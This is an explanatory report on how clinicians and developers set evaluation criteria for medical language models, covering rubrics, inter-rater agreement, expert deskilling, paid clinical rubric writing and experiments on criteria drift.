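# Setting evaluation criteria for medical language models together with clinicians

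## What evaluation criteria are and how clinicians come into them

A medical language model generates text in reply to health questions from patients or clinicians. Evaluation criteria define what a good reply looks like, and someone has to decide on them before anyone can test the model. Each criterion describes one thing a reply should or should not do, such as warn about a drug interaction. Developers usually run the tests, but it is mostly doctors, nurses and pharmacists who know what a patient needs to hear. These clinicians can join late, to score replies under someone else's instructions, or early, to help set the instructions. It is an open question which arrangement gives better tests, though the question hardly arises when the tests consist of exam questions.

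### Exam questions and patients' questions

An exam question has one right answer because its writers design it to have one. The *Item-Writing Guide* of the US National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME, 2021) gives the example of a 32-year-old man whose limbs have grown weaker over four days, shortly after a respiratory infection. The candidate picks the most likely diagnosis from five. The four wrong options are all possible, but the five can be ranked by likelihood, and experts agree that Guillain-Barré syndrome is the most likely. A candidate should usually be able to answer with the options covered.

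The guide also gives an example of a flawed item, which asks which findings go with ventricular septal defects (holes between the heart's lower chambers) in children. Experts give different answers because each has to assume how severe the defect is, how old the child is and whether anyone has treated it. The remedy is to add text, perhaps a lot of it, until nothing is left to assume. But patients who type a question into a chatbot leave out details such as their age or their other medicines, so the model has to guess, ask or hedge. Several quite different replies may then be sound. *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark built from Chinese online consultations, gives this as its reason for not matching replies against a single correct one.

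Models now do very well on exams. In *From Small to Large* (2026), the strongest of twelve current models beat the human-expert baseline on two multiple-choice medical benchmarks. However, the strongest models could also reconstruct about 25% of the hidden questions from the answer choices alone, which suggests that those questions were in their training data. How well such scores predict free-text performance seems to depend on the task. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) cites a 39.43% fall in performance when questions changed from multiple choice to open response. *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026), however, found a correlation of 0.948 between 23 models' multiple-choice and free-text accuracy on the content of discharge summaries. The answers to those questions are in the patient's record, so free-text responses can be checked against it.

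Conversation with the public is even less like an exam. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study of 1,298 people, models working alone identified the condition in 94.9% of cases, while people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are old, and the figures may not hold for current ones. But the failure arose in the exchange between person and model, which exams do not test.

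### Ways to score an open answer

The oldest method compares the model's answer with a reference answer that an expert has written and the evaluators treat as correct. Software can make the comparison. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) explains that some measures count the short runs of words that the two texts share, so they give lower scores to correct answers that are worded differently. Other measures compare meaning, but can overlook a "not" or a wrong number.

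Rating scales don't require a reference answer. A rater reads the model's answer and scores it, say from 1 to 5, for accuracy or empathy. Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, reviewed 142 studies and sorted the qualities that raters scored into 17 dimensions. Scales take little work to set up, since one set serves every question, but each rater has to decide what "accurate" covers.

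A rubric puts more of that decision in writing, as a set of criteria that usually carry points and are often specific to one question. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) requires each criterion to call for a yes-or-no judgement on exactly one thing, avoid overlap with the other criteria, and fit the particular conversation. Together the criteria should capture everything a physician would care about in the answer, which is probably the hardest requirement to meet.

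Any of these methods can use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's answers. McKinney and colleagues advise evaluators to use the same judge throughout a study, choose one from a different model family than the models under test (models tend to favour their own family's output), and check a sample of its scores against human raters. Using a judge makes scoring faster but does not determine what the criteria should be.

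### A rubric at work

In an invented example, a patient asks, "My doctor has just started me on lisinopril for blood pressure. I take ibuprofen most days for my back. Is that all right?" A short rubric for the answer might look like this.

| No. | Criterion | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explains that regular ibuprofen can raise blood pressure or weaken the effect of lisinopril | +5 |
| 2 | Warns that the two drugs together can harm the kidneys | +5 |
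| 3 | Tells the patient to check with the prescriber or a pharmacist before carrying on with daily ibuprofen | +4 |
| 4 | Asks whether the patient has kidney disease or takes a diuretic (water tablet) | +6 |
| 5 | Tells the patient to stop lisinopril without consulting the prescriber | −8 |

The score is the points earned divided by the maximum positive points, here 20:

score = (points for every criterion met, negative ones included) / (sum of the positive points)

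Answer A explains both dangers and refers the patient to a pharmacist, but includes no questions. It scores 5 + 5 + 4 = 14 points. Answer B explains the effect on blood pressure, refers the patient to a pharmacist and includes questions about kidney disease and diuretics, but doesn't warn about the kidneys. It scores 5 + 4 + 6 = 15 points. If A had also told the patient to stop lisinopril, it would have met criterion 5 and its total would have dropped to 6 points, a score of 0.30.

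Someone might remove criterion 4 because they think a chatbot should answer questions, not ask them, or they might keep it but reduce it from 6 points to 4.

| Rubric | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| As written | 14/20 = 0.70 | 15/20 = 0.75 |
| Without criterion 4 | 14/14 = 1.00 | 9/14 = 0.64 |
| Criterion 4 worth 4 points | 14/18 = 0.78 | 13/18 = 0.72 |

Either change puts A ahead, even though the answers themselves are the same. The ranking depends on whether a missing history matters more than an explicit warning, which is largely a clinical question. Real rubrics contain equally debatable choices. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reprints a rubric from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations, for a patient whose neck hurts from leaning over a phone. An answer gains 6 points for suggesting less texting and more calls, and loses 5 for failing to recommend professional help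 if symptoms such as tingling or weakness get worse.

### Whether raters agree

Two people with the same rubric may still differ over whether an answer "warns" the patient. Inter-rater agreement is how often independent raters give the same judgement. The raw percentage flatters them when one verdict is very common, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

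Suppose two physicians judge 100 answers on criterion 3. Both say yes to 80 and both say no to 5. Only the first says yes to another 10, and only the second says yes to the remaining 5. Observed agreement is therefore 0.85. The first said yes 90 times and the second 85 times, so by chance they would both say yes at a rate of 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765 and both say no at a rate of 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.015, for an expected agreement of 0.78. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78), or about 0.32. *Inter- and intraobserver agreement of three classification systems for lateral clavicle fractures* uses bands from Landis and Koch, under which this kappa is only "fair". If each physician had said yes to half the answers, the same observed agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70, or "substantial". Landis and Koch offered no evidence for their cut-offs, so the labels deserve little weight.

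Agreement also varies with what the raters judge. Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *CQA-EVAL*, hired six physicians to rate 300 answers to real patients' questions, sometimes as a whole and sometimes sentence by sentence. On a variant of kappa, agreement about correctness was 0.74 for whole answers and about 0.9 for sentences, while agreement about relevance was 0.71 for whole answers and about 0.3 for sentences. Agreement on whether an answer communicated risks was low in both cases, between 0.24 and 0.43. Bologna and colleagues suggest that this last judgement is hard in itself, because the rater has to work out what the answer should have contained. A high kappa shows only that raters read a criterion the same way, so they could agree perfectly on a rubric that lacks criterion 4.

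### Six decisions, and who takes part in them

An evaluation involves six decisions, roughly in the order below, though teams often go back to an earlier one. A labeller assigns labels or scores under instructions someone else has fixed. A co-designer decides goals and criteria together with technical staff, and either side can change them.

| Decision | In the ibuprofen example | Labeller | Co-designer |
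|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Give safe first advice, or only direct people to a pharmacist | No part | Says what these patients most need |
| Cases | Which questions go into the test | No part | Adds questions that clinics often hear |
| Criteria | The five rows of the rubric | Applies them | Adds, rewrites or removes them |
| Weights | 6 points or 4 for asking about kidney disease | No part | Argues for one or the other |
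| Scoring | How judgements turn into a number | Supplies the judgements | Helps to choose the rule |
| Pass mark | The score a model needs before patients use it | No part | Says which failures rule a model out |

Scoring also involves clinical choices, though it looks like the most technical of the six. *ConRub-Med* (2026) has one set of judge instructions that allows only yes or no, and another that separates "missing" from "wrong" and penalises "wrong". Under yes or no, an answer that never mentions the kidneys fails criterion 2 just as one that calls the combination good for them does. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) allows half credit on some criteria. One model's answer fully met one of seven criteria and partly met three, scoring 35.71 out of 100. Without half credit, it would have scored 14.29.

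Negative totals also need a rule. An answer that only told the patient to stop lisinopril would score −8/20, or −0.40. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, raise any negative score to zero, while *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) leaves it negative and limits only the average over all conversations. Averaging this dangerous answer with answer A, which scored 0.70, gives 0.35 under the first rule and 0.15 under the second. Results also depend on whether raters score whole answers or individual sentences. In Bologna and colleagues' study, the physician-written answers came clearly last on correctness when raters scored whole answers (0.78, against 0.92 and 0.93 for the two models), but were level with the better model when raters scored sentences (0.99 against 0.98).

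Most projects fall between labelling and full co-design, the only arrangement in which clinicians also help set the goal and the pass mark. In Bologna and colleagues' study, the physicians were labellers, while the researchers chose the three dimensions from earlier studies and wrote the codebooks. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025) gave three experts finished criteria for scoring medical benchmarks, and the experts then met to settle what the ambiguous ones meant. For *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), physicians comment on a draft rubric, and if a comment doesn't supply full wording, the author writes it and the physician confirms it. The physicians who worked on *MedRealMM* could go further and remove criteria that followed the original doctor's reply too closely. *ClinConsensus* (2026) uses criteria that experts defined, and its developers set the number at 30 per case after a pilot batch and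 a discussion with medical experts. Tam and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital committee in which clinicians lead the choice of dimensions and raters help refine the guidelines after a first batch of ten outputs.

This report examines the thesis that technical staff and clinicians should settle goals and criteria together, rather than clinicians only labelling or scoring outputs. In the ibuprofen example, a labeller who notices that criterion 4 is missing has nowhere to record it, so the scores look complete. Developers also cannot collect a full list of criteria from clinicians in advance, because some clinical knowledge is tacit (people use it reliably but cannot fully state it) and because people revise their criteria as they read outputs, which researchers call criteria drift. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) reports that critics use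 the term "pseudo-participation" for design work in which people only select or evaluate predefined choices. In the 80 papers on participatory AI that it analysed, most projects consulted people on particular details but did not let them make the key decisions. The thesis could still turn out wrong in practice, because physicians who review a draft might arrive at the same criteria as co-designers would, which would make the extra meetings unnecessary.

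There is a good case for the ordinary division of labour. Expert time is scarce, and *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) gives reliance on it as the reason open-ended evaluation is hard to scale. Labelling takes little of that time. Bologna and colleagues paid 25 dollars an hour, and a whole-answer rating took about four minutes, so three ratings for each of 300 answers come to roughly 60 hours and 1,500 dollars. Labellers can also work in parallel, without waiting for a meeting. Fixed criteria let researchers compare models and pool results across studies, which McKinney and colleagues say ad hoc rubrics prevent, and a pass mark set in advance is harder to adjust in favour of a preferred model. The division also helps keep ratings independent. Clinicians who have spent months shaping a system may want it to succeed, and raters who have discussed their differences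 no longer give independent ratings, so their kappa partly reflects the discussion. A team can address some of these concerns by having one group of clinicians write the criteria and another apply them, but then it needs more clinicians.

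## Clinicians as labellers: what developers and published studies report

Developers have not always had such careful reasons for limiting experts to labelling. *The Deskilling of Domain Expertise in AI Development* (Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan, 2022) draws on 68 interviews with AI developers building systems for low-resource settings, where money, equipment and ready-made data are scarce. These projects depended on domain experts, such as farmers and radiologists, but the developers saw them mainly as data collectors and gave them repeatable, standardised tasks.

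When the data was poor, the developers blamed the collectors' work habits. They described field experts as corrupt, lazy or non-compliant, or thought of them as part of the dataset. They turned to tighter discipline, hoping it would produce better data. Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan instead recommend that developers treat domain experts as full technical experts who help create both the datasets and the models. They also want developers to account for the "surplus labour" in AI models, presumably the work that nobody pays for or credits.

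Interviews with developers show what developers believed, not whether the collectors were careless. The complaint about data was probably well founded. Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021), in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, had studied high-stakes AI projects in India, Africa and the United States. They put the prevalence of "data cascades", in which data problems cause harm later in a project, at 92%. But they traced the cascades to developers' habit of undervaluing data quality. Both explanations could be true, since a health worker may well fill in a form carelessly if it has no space for what matters.

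Physicians' dislike of labelling predates both studies and is not confined to poor settings. *Machine Teaching by Domain Experts* (Pinhanez, 2019) argued that labelling turns anyone who does it into a "machine feeder", from anonymous crowd workers to physicians who specialise in rare cancers. People get bored, make mistakes and use concepts inconsistently over time, and senior experts seem to dislike the role most. Pinhanez compared the process to mincing beef to fit it through a tube and expecting a steak at the other end. He also expected this bottleneck to bring on a winter for deep learning. That winter did not come, so models can evidently learn a good deal from knowledge broken up in this way, but his point about bored experts doesn't depend on the forecast.

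### What 112 publications asked experts to do

In *What Makes An Expert?*, Díaz and Smith (2024) studied how experts are involved across machine learning. They searched the titles in a large computer science bibliography for phrases such as "domain expert" and "human expert", and kept 112 publications that described building a system or part of one. For each, they recorded what made someone an expert, when that person took part and in what role.

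Fifty-one of the publications gave no explicit definition of an expert or non-expert, and Díaz and Smith could not infer one in 29 of those. One team's "experts in biology" were three graduate students and an undergraduate. Authors who gave a basis for expertise usually cited a degree, a certificate or a job. Readers of a medical evaluation have the same problem when its authors say only that "clinical experts" scored the answers, since a kidney specialist and a final-year student would probably notice different things.

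Experts filled some roles much more often than others. The table below shows how often they filled each of four roles, and one publication can count more than once. It leaves out experts who only tried out a system, had no direct role or had an unclear role.

| Role | What the expert did | Times |
|---|---|---|
| Source of data | Labelled examples or supplied other data, sometimes by being recorded | 52 |
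| Informant | Defined or checked facts about an established process | 32 |
| Consultant | Gave insight into the problem without designing any component | 18 |
| Designer | Helped decide what the system should do or how it should work | 4 |

Only four cases involved experts in deciding what an algorithm should predict and how people should use it. In most publications, experts took part in a single phase. In a typical medical example, experts read the breathing waveforms of patients on ventilators so that developers could test whether an algorithm detected a mismatch between patient and machine. The developers had already chosen to detect this mismatch.

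Tasks like these draw mostly on what Díaz and Smith call textbook knowledge, facts that a person can memorise and repeat. They don't use the tacit knowledge that clinicians apply to an unusual case, or what clinicians know about how colleagues, equipment and their organisation affect a decision. A few researchers have sought this kind of knowledge. One team working on sepsis recruited clinicians who had managed such patients and asked them to make decisions in simulations from experience rather than guidelines. Selecting labellers by credentials can also miss relevant knowledge. When researchers wanted to identify tweets that might predict violence, community members recognised details of gang interactions that trained social work students had missed.

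Díaz and Smith call this pattern deskilling, meaning the use of experts in ways that ignore or devalue the breadth and depth of their knowledge. Medical writers more often use the word for the loss of professional skills through reliance on AI. Communications of the ACM reports that detection of precancerous lesions fell from 28.4% to 22.4% when AI was not in use, and Scientific American cites a survey in which 77% of US physicians worried about losing skills. The two can occur separately. A physician who labels scans all afternoon uses little of their diagnostic skill but may not lose any of it.

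A title search misses every project without "expert" in its paper's title, and authors rarely write up every meeting, so experts probably shaped goals more often than the four cases suggest. Most of the examples that Díaz and Smith cite from their sample also predate today's chatbots. Still, an earlier version of the review, *(Re)Defining Expertise in Machine Learning Development* (Díaz and Smith, 2023), similarly found experts involved in decisions about what a system should do in only 2 of 96 publications. Neither version tests whether more expert involvement would have produced better systems.

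### What has changed, and why developers still standardise

More recent accounts describe closer collaboration, including in the kind of setting that the 68 interviews covered. *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts* (Varuvel Dennison, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with ten developers and seven domain experts about eight working systems, three of them in health. One of the three, ASHABot, answers questions from community health workers in India. Its domain experts receive the day's conversations by email, look for errors and ask the developers for fixes. When the state of Rajasthan introduced payments for families with a baby girl, the experts noticed that the bot could not answer questions about the payments and added the policy to its knowledge base. They were deciding what information the system needed, which goes beyond labelling.

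It is hard to say how common this has become. Varuvel Dennison and colleagues chose non-profit systems that were already in use, and counted as domain experts only people who worked closely with developers, field staff and users, so their sample was almost certain to show collaboration. Two of the four authors had helped to build some of the tools, though neither took part in the interviews. The teams checked for inaccurate and openly dangerous answers but, even with close collaboration, gave no attention to subtler harms such as caste bias because they lacked time and resources.

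Others doubt that attitudes have changed much. According to a 2026 post on the blog of the journal Big Data & Society, developers still overrate AI and underrate workers' expertise, and recent gains in capability may make this worse as developers move into socially complex work, especially in occupations that society undervalues. This is more a warning extrapolated from past deployments than a measurement.

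But developers have good reasons to standardise labelling tasks, even when they respect the labellers. PROMPTS, another of the health systems that Varuvel Dennison and colleagues studied, answers text messages about pregnancy and birth from about 350,000 women in Ghana, Kenya and Nigeria. People labelled roughly 100,000 messages by hand to train a classifier that passes emergencies to a human helpdesk. If each annotator had used their own definition of "emergency", the classifier would have learned a mixture of definitions, and nobody could have told its mistakes apart from differences between annotators. There were also too many messages for a team to discuss in meetings. A fixed task also reduces other obstacles that Díaz and Smith list, such as the time it takes to learn a new field, the price of experts' time, and the gap between how an expert explains something and the form a system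 can use.

Standardising can also do harm, depending on how managers treat disagreement. *Making Data Work Count* (2023) describes annotation work in which managers reward accuracy and speed and penalise variance, so annotators are seen mainly as possible sources of error. The paper is not about physicians, but the mechanism would apply to them. Suppose nine clinicians mark a pregnant woman's message as routine, and a tenth marks it as urgent because she mentions a headache and swollen hands, which can be signs of pre-eclampsia. If labels are judged by agreement, the tenth clinician's label counts as the error. A free-text box might preserve that clinician's observation, but only in part. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), teaching experts said that short written responses did not fully express their reasoning.

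### Getting expertise without authority

Developers who want more than labels from clinicians usually cannot insist on it, because a hospital's data scientists cannot require a consultant to attend a meeting. Narayanan, Vendraminelli and Karunakaran studied this problem from 2019 to 2023 at a large fashion company for *Eliciting Domain Expertise in the Absence of Formal Authority*. The setting is very different from medicine, but it let them compare a success and a failure by the same team of AI developers.

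In the successful project, ten employees called allocators decided how much stock each of about 180 stores received, and all ten reported to one person. The developers approached the head of supply chain, who led them to the head of allocators, who told each allocator to offer times for interviews. The allocators explained that they often overruled the software's sales forecasts. When a developer asked how they knew when to do so, one replied that it was hard to explain, "a feeling you get after doing this for a while". Having learned that the forecasts were poor, the developers built a better forecasting model behind the same screen, without ever having to put that feeling into words. By early 2022 every allocator was using the new model.

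The other project concerned staff schedules in the same stores. The experts were about 180 store managers under 36 district managers, and nobody could introduce the developers to all of them. The developers picked nine store managers and reached five. On one visit they waited almost half an hour and then saw only an assistant, because scheduling was a small part of a store manager's job and helping the developers with it was an even smaller part.

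The people the developers did reach disagreed about what a good schedule was. The finance team wanted payroll to stay below a set share of sales. District managers wanted staffing to follow the flow of customers, while store managers wanted to protect the hours of their most experienced staff to keep up morale. One store manager admitted to entering arbitrary numbers in the finance team's spreadsheet until it showed the required percentage. The developers eventually adopted the finance team's measure, largely because that team was the most involved. In a twenty-store trial, their tool made no difference to revenue or costs, and the company scrapped it in November 2023.

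Narayanan and colleagues conclude that developers get expertise more easily when it is clear who is in charge of a task, when the task is central to the experts' work, and when different experts do it similarly. Where these conditions are missing, they suggest giving developers some formal authority, such as a deadline by which experts must answer a meeting request, or appointing go-betweens who have that authority. Two projects in one company can't establish these conclusions in general, because the projects differed in many respects. But the team's inexperience alone can't explain the failure, because it came after the success.

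Criteria for medical answers are probably more like staff schedules than stock. A family doctor, a pharmacist and a kidney specialist might each handle the ibuprofen question from the previous section differently, and evaluating a chatbot is peripheral to all their jobs. A team that interviewed them separately would have three partial lists of criteria and would still have to choose between them. It might then adopt the standard of whoever answered its emails, much as the developers at the fashion company did. This is a reason to have the groups agree on a goal together, although the study doesn't show that a joint meeting would have worked.

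Experts also have reason to be wary. By the end of 2023 the company employed about half as many allocators as before, because the new forecasts needed less human correction.

### Physicians by the hour

Paying clinicians is another way to work around the lack of authority. Companies now recruit physicians and other professionals to write and grade material for AI developers, and pay them by the hour. Mercor's *Healthcare & Clinical Experts* page lists rates of 50 to 180 dollars an hour, and 130 to 180 dollars for specialists in internal medicine, emergency medicine and cardiology. The work includes comparing models' answers, writing "gold-standard" reference answers, inventing patient cases and writing rubrics. It is remote, with no fixed hours or long-term commitment.

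In *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, Gold reported for CNN in 2026 that an analyst at the research firm PitchBook valued the industry at 17 billion dollars or more. Mercor worked with tens of thousands of experts across many fields and paid them over a million dollars a day in total. Its annualised revenue had grown from 1 million to more than 500 million dollars in under two years. Developers at this end of the market are willing to pay for expertise, a considerable change from the attitudes that Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan recorded.

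Bologna and colleagues paid about 1,500 dollars for 900 physician ratings. At Mercor's rates for physicians, the same ratings would cost between 7,800 and 10,800 dollars, before any fee to the company. A developer paying that much has a strong reason to define the task tightly and avoid open-ended meetings.

Flexible work can also be insecure. An investigation published by the Pulitzer Center counted more than 5,770 postings for AI tutors and trainers by another company, Mindrift, in about four months, and found that such companies did not promise work. The investigation was not specific to physicians, and a cardiologist with a hospital salary can afford an idle month better than most. But irregular work also makes the criteria harder to maintain, because the physician who wrote a rubric in March may no longer be on the project when a model's answers reveal a gap in it in May.

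### Whether writing a rubric to order is labelling

Mercor tells applicants that the work is closer to senior-level clinical reasoning than to "redundant data labeling". The company is recruiting, so it has a reason to describe the work this way, but the claim has some merit because a physician who writes a rubric is writing the instructions that labellers follow. According to Gold, Mercor's experts consult other experts in their field before creating their rubrics. For the ibuprofen question, a physician could include the criterion on asking about kidney disease and give it 6 points. The 262 physicians who wrote criteria for HealthBench also did more than score responses.

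The client may not keep the criterion. Suppose the client wants a model that always answers in one message and never asks the user anything. The physician would have to leave out the question about kidney disease, or include it and risk the client deleting it later without telling her. She might think the brief itself is unsafe, but she accepted the job of writing a rubric for it. Mercor does list "production readiness" among the things its experts review, which is close to asking them about a pass mark, but giving an opinion on readiness doesn't give them a vote on release.

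So a physician who writes rubrics to a client's brief has a role between labeller and co-designer. Of the six decisions in an evaluation, she has a large part in the criteria and often in the cases, and perhaps some say over the weights, while the client sets the goal and the pass mark. In practice, the difference from co-design depends on whether she can ask the client to revise the brief and whether anyone tells her what happened to her criteria. These terms could vary widely between projects, and neither Mercor's page nor Gold's report describes them.

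Missing criteria matter more because developers often use these rubrics for training as well as testing. As Gold explains, the grades are fed back into the model, which learns to produce answers that score well. If no criterion covers asking about kidney disease, training may not reward the model for asking about it at all.

Mercor also hired comedians from the *Harvard Lampoon*, a humour magazine, to write rubrics that would make a model funnier, but found that people disagree about what is funny. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, told Gold that the answer was to find experts who knew how humour varied from place to place. Hiring better experts was not enough, though, because someone first has to decide whom the model should amuse, and the comedians could not settle that in their rubrics. A physician writing criteria for health advice needs a similar decision about which patients will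 read the advice and what care they can reach.

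## Why criteria change when people see model outputs: two experiments

Even a physician who knows exactly which patients will read a chatbot's advice may be unable to write all the criteria before seeing the model's outputs. Researchers have studied this in two small experiments. In one, software developers wrote and revised criteria while grading outputs. In the other, dietitians, maths teachers, lay people and models wrote criteria before and after reading some outputs.

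### How EvalGen turns grades into checks

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes EvalGen, a tool for developers who want to test a model's outputs for a prompt they have written. Few developers want to read hundreds of outputs by hand, so they often use code or an LLM judge to check them. They then need to know whether these automatic checks match their own judgement, which EvalGen estimates from a small number of human grades.

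1. GPT-4 reads the developer's prompt and suggests criteria in plain language, such as a word limit. The developer edits them, deletes some and adds others. Developers who prefer to look first can grade at least five outputs before this step.
2. For each criterion, GPT-4 writes several candidate checks. A check is either a short piece of code or an instruction to an LLM judge, and it passes or fails each output.
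3. While the tool runs the candidates on all the outputs, the developer grades some of the same outputs as good or bad. The tool alternates between outputs that look suspect and outputs that look sound, so that the developer sees both.
4. For each criterion, the tool keeps the candidate that best matches the grades.
5. The developer sees a report card on how well the chosen checks match the grades, and can start again.

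The report card rests on two measures, in which "good" and "bad" mean whatever the developer graded as good or bad:

coverage = (bad outputs that at least one check fails) / (all bad outputs)

false failure rate = (good outputs that at least one check fails) / (all good outputs)

EvalGen combines them into a single figure, the harmonic mean of coverage and (1 − false failure rate), which it calls alignment.

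Suppose a developer grades 40 outputs, 10 as bad and 30 as good, and the checks fail 6 of the bad ones and 3 of the good ones. Coverage is 0.60, the false failure rate is 0.10 and alignment is 0.72. Adding another check might catch 2 more bad outputs but wrongly fail 6 more good ones. Coverage would rise to 0.80 and the false failure rate to 0.30. Alignment would rise to about 0.75, even though the checks would now reject 9 of the 30 good outputs. In a clinic, that could be a reasonable trade-off if a nurse rereads the rejected outputs, but a poor one if the patient gets no answer.

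Both measures also depend on the grades staying the same. If the developer rereads the outputs and changes 5 grades from good to bad, and the original checks had passed all 5 of those outputs, coverage falls from 0.60 to 0.40 and alignment from 0.72 to about 0.55, even though the outputs and checks are unchanged.

Shankar and colleagues tried the method on 84 records of conversations between doctors and patients. GPT-3.5-Turbo had to extract symptoms, medicines and other details without identifying the patient, and the researchers graded 27 of the 84 outputs as bad. Using 16 of these grades, EvalGen chose three checks that caught a third of the bad outputs and failed 10% of the good ones. An older tool that takes no human input on criteria got the same results but needed five checks. Human input helped more on a set of product descriptions, where EvalGen caught 73% of the bad outputs and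 the older tool caught 49%. The researchers had chosen the medical criteria themselves: a word limit, the presence of six required fields and the absence of personal details. None of these covered whether the extracted medicines were right, which a clinician would probably have put first.

### What nine developers did with it

In the main study, nine people who build products on language models used EvalGen while thinking aloud. They were the first nine suitable people to answer a Twitter post, and included software engineers, machine learning scientists, start-up executives and consultants. The model had to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and write a sentence describing each person or thing. Participants had up to 40 minutes to produce a set of checks they liked.

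Eight of the nine were pleasantly surprised by the criteria GPT-4 suggested. But as they graded, five wanted to add criteria because they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing ones. Two participants had required every extracted item to be a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require this of only most items. Another noticed that the model sometimes copied a hashtag, as in "#Nike", and sometimes wrote just "Nike", and had to decide whether "Nike" was acceptable. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this participant said.

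Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift, and describe it as a catch-22, because people need criteria to grade outputs but find out what their criteria are by grading. The two participants who started by grading found it useful, but people who graded first still refined their criteria as they graded more, and sometimes changed earlier grades. One participant twice marked an output as bad, without believing it was, to stay consistent with earlier grades. Participants' ratings of whether the finished checks matched their grades ranged from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale. Shankar and colleagues attribute the low ratings mainly to people's uncertainty about their own criteria.

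They conclude that nobody can settle criteria completely before reading outputs. They doubt that more time would help, because participants were adapting their criteria to the model's behaviour and new outputs keep arriving. They may be right, but a 40-minute session can't show it, and only three participants went through the process twice. The task may also have exaggerated the effect. The participants knew a lot about software, but picking names out of tweets is not a profession, so unlike dietitians, they had no professional standard to start from.

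### Criteria from experts, lay people and models, before and after

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, recruited five registered dietitians, with twelve years' experience on average, and five maths teachers. They also recruited ten lay people, five who had used a dietitian and five who had used a tutor. Five models did the same exercise. Each participant worked on three questions in one field. The nutrition questions came from someone choosing a breakfast cereal to help control their blood sugar, a young woman with Crohn's disease and a man who wanted to lose weight and gain muscle.

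Participants read a question and spent about ten minutes writing criteria for a good answer. They then read answers from three models and spent about fifteen minutes adding or refining criteria.

Before they saw any answer, the dietitians set limits on added sugar and minimum amounts of fibre and protein, and worked out acceptable calorie deficits for the man who wanted to lose weight. They also wanted the model to ask the person questions, for instance about their dietary history. Each dietitian wrote an average of 2.6 criteria of this kind in advance, while the lay users and the models wrote none. Asking about kidney disease in the ibuprofen example is a criterion of the same kind, which experts seem able to supply without seeing an answer and others seem to miss more often than not.

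Each figure in the table is the average number of criteria per person or per model, summed over the three nutrition questions. The "after" columns count criteria that participants added or refined, so a lower figure there doesn't mean anyone dropped criteria.

| Who wrote them | Accuracy and guidance, before | Accuracy and guidance, after | Clarity, format and tone, before | Clarity, format and tone, after |
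|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dietitians | 22.0 | 18.2 | 0.4 | 7.4 |
| Lay users | 16.0 | 9.6 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Models | 25.4 | 22.4 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

The models wrote the most criteria, but theirs were generic and mostly restated the question. The dietitians wrote almost no criteria about presentation until they saw model outputs, and then they wrote many. They also kept adding criteria about content. When an answer recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, one dietitian added a criterion ruling out both. Another dietitian wanted the model to call a cereal's sugar content "high", not "likely high", if it exceeded 20% of the recommended daily value.

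Criteria drift therefore occurred again, this time among people with expertise in the subject. But the experts also wrote detailed, usable criteria from the question alone, so much of the clinical content is easier to specify in advance than the earlier experiment suggests. Some of the criteria they added later may have reflected what they liked in the particular answers they read more than what makes nutritional advice good. After reading the outputs, dietitians, lay users and models all began to write criteria for features that the outputs already had, such as bulleted lists and an encouraging tone.

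Szymanski and colleagues raise this worry and compare it to overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely and does badly on new ones. Because everyone in a field read the same answers, the study can't show whether different answers would have led to different criteria. It also had no group that spent a further fifteen minutes without outputs, so it can't rule out that people would have thought of some of the later criteria anyway if they had kept thinking.

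They advise having experts write criteria from the question alone and review outputs later if the budget allows. They haven't tested this workflow, or whether the experts' criteria lead to more reliable scores. Both experiments show that people who read outputs find things to change in their criteria. But the participants wrote their criteria on their own, so neither experiment shows that clinicians and developers do better together.

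### Four reasons why a criterion may be missing at the start

Neither experiment shows why people miss criteria the first time. There are at least four possible explanations, and they call for different remedies.

Experts may be relying on tacit knowledge. Jha's *The Tacit-Explicit Connection* draws on the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, we can pick out a face from thousands without being able to say how. Polanyi also described how a medical student learning to read chest X-rays gradually stops noticing the ribs and begins to see the lungs. Doctors who teach seem to have the same difficulty explaining what they know. The study *we can know more than we can tell* found that general practice supervisors' expertise was hard to turn into explicit teaching protocols and rules. In an evaluation, a family doctor might find a model's reply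 to the father of a feverish toddler too reassuring, even though it lists all the right warning signs. She would not have written a criterion about this beforehand, and might struggle to write one now.

Something like this happened with EvalGen. Two participants had the same criterion, that the output should contain no hashtags, but their shared wording hid a disagreement about whether the model could extract "Nike" from "#Nike". Still, tacit knowledge can't account for most of the drift. Reading outputs led people to write many new criteria, so they were able to put their standards into words and mostly needed a reminder. Clinicians can also be very explicit when that is their job. For *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), seven specialists wrote criteria for each item, in wording that separates "suggestive of" from "diagnostic of", and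 two independent reviewers settled the disputed ones.

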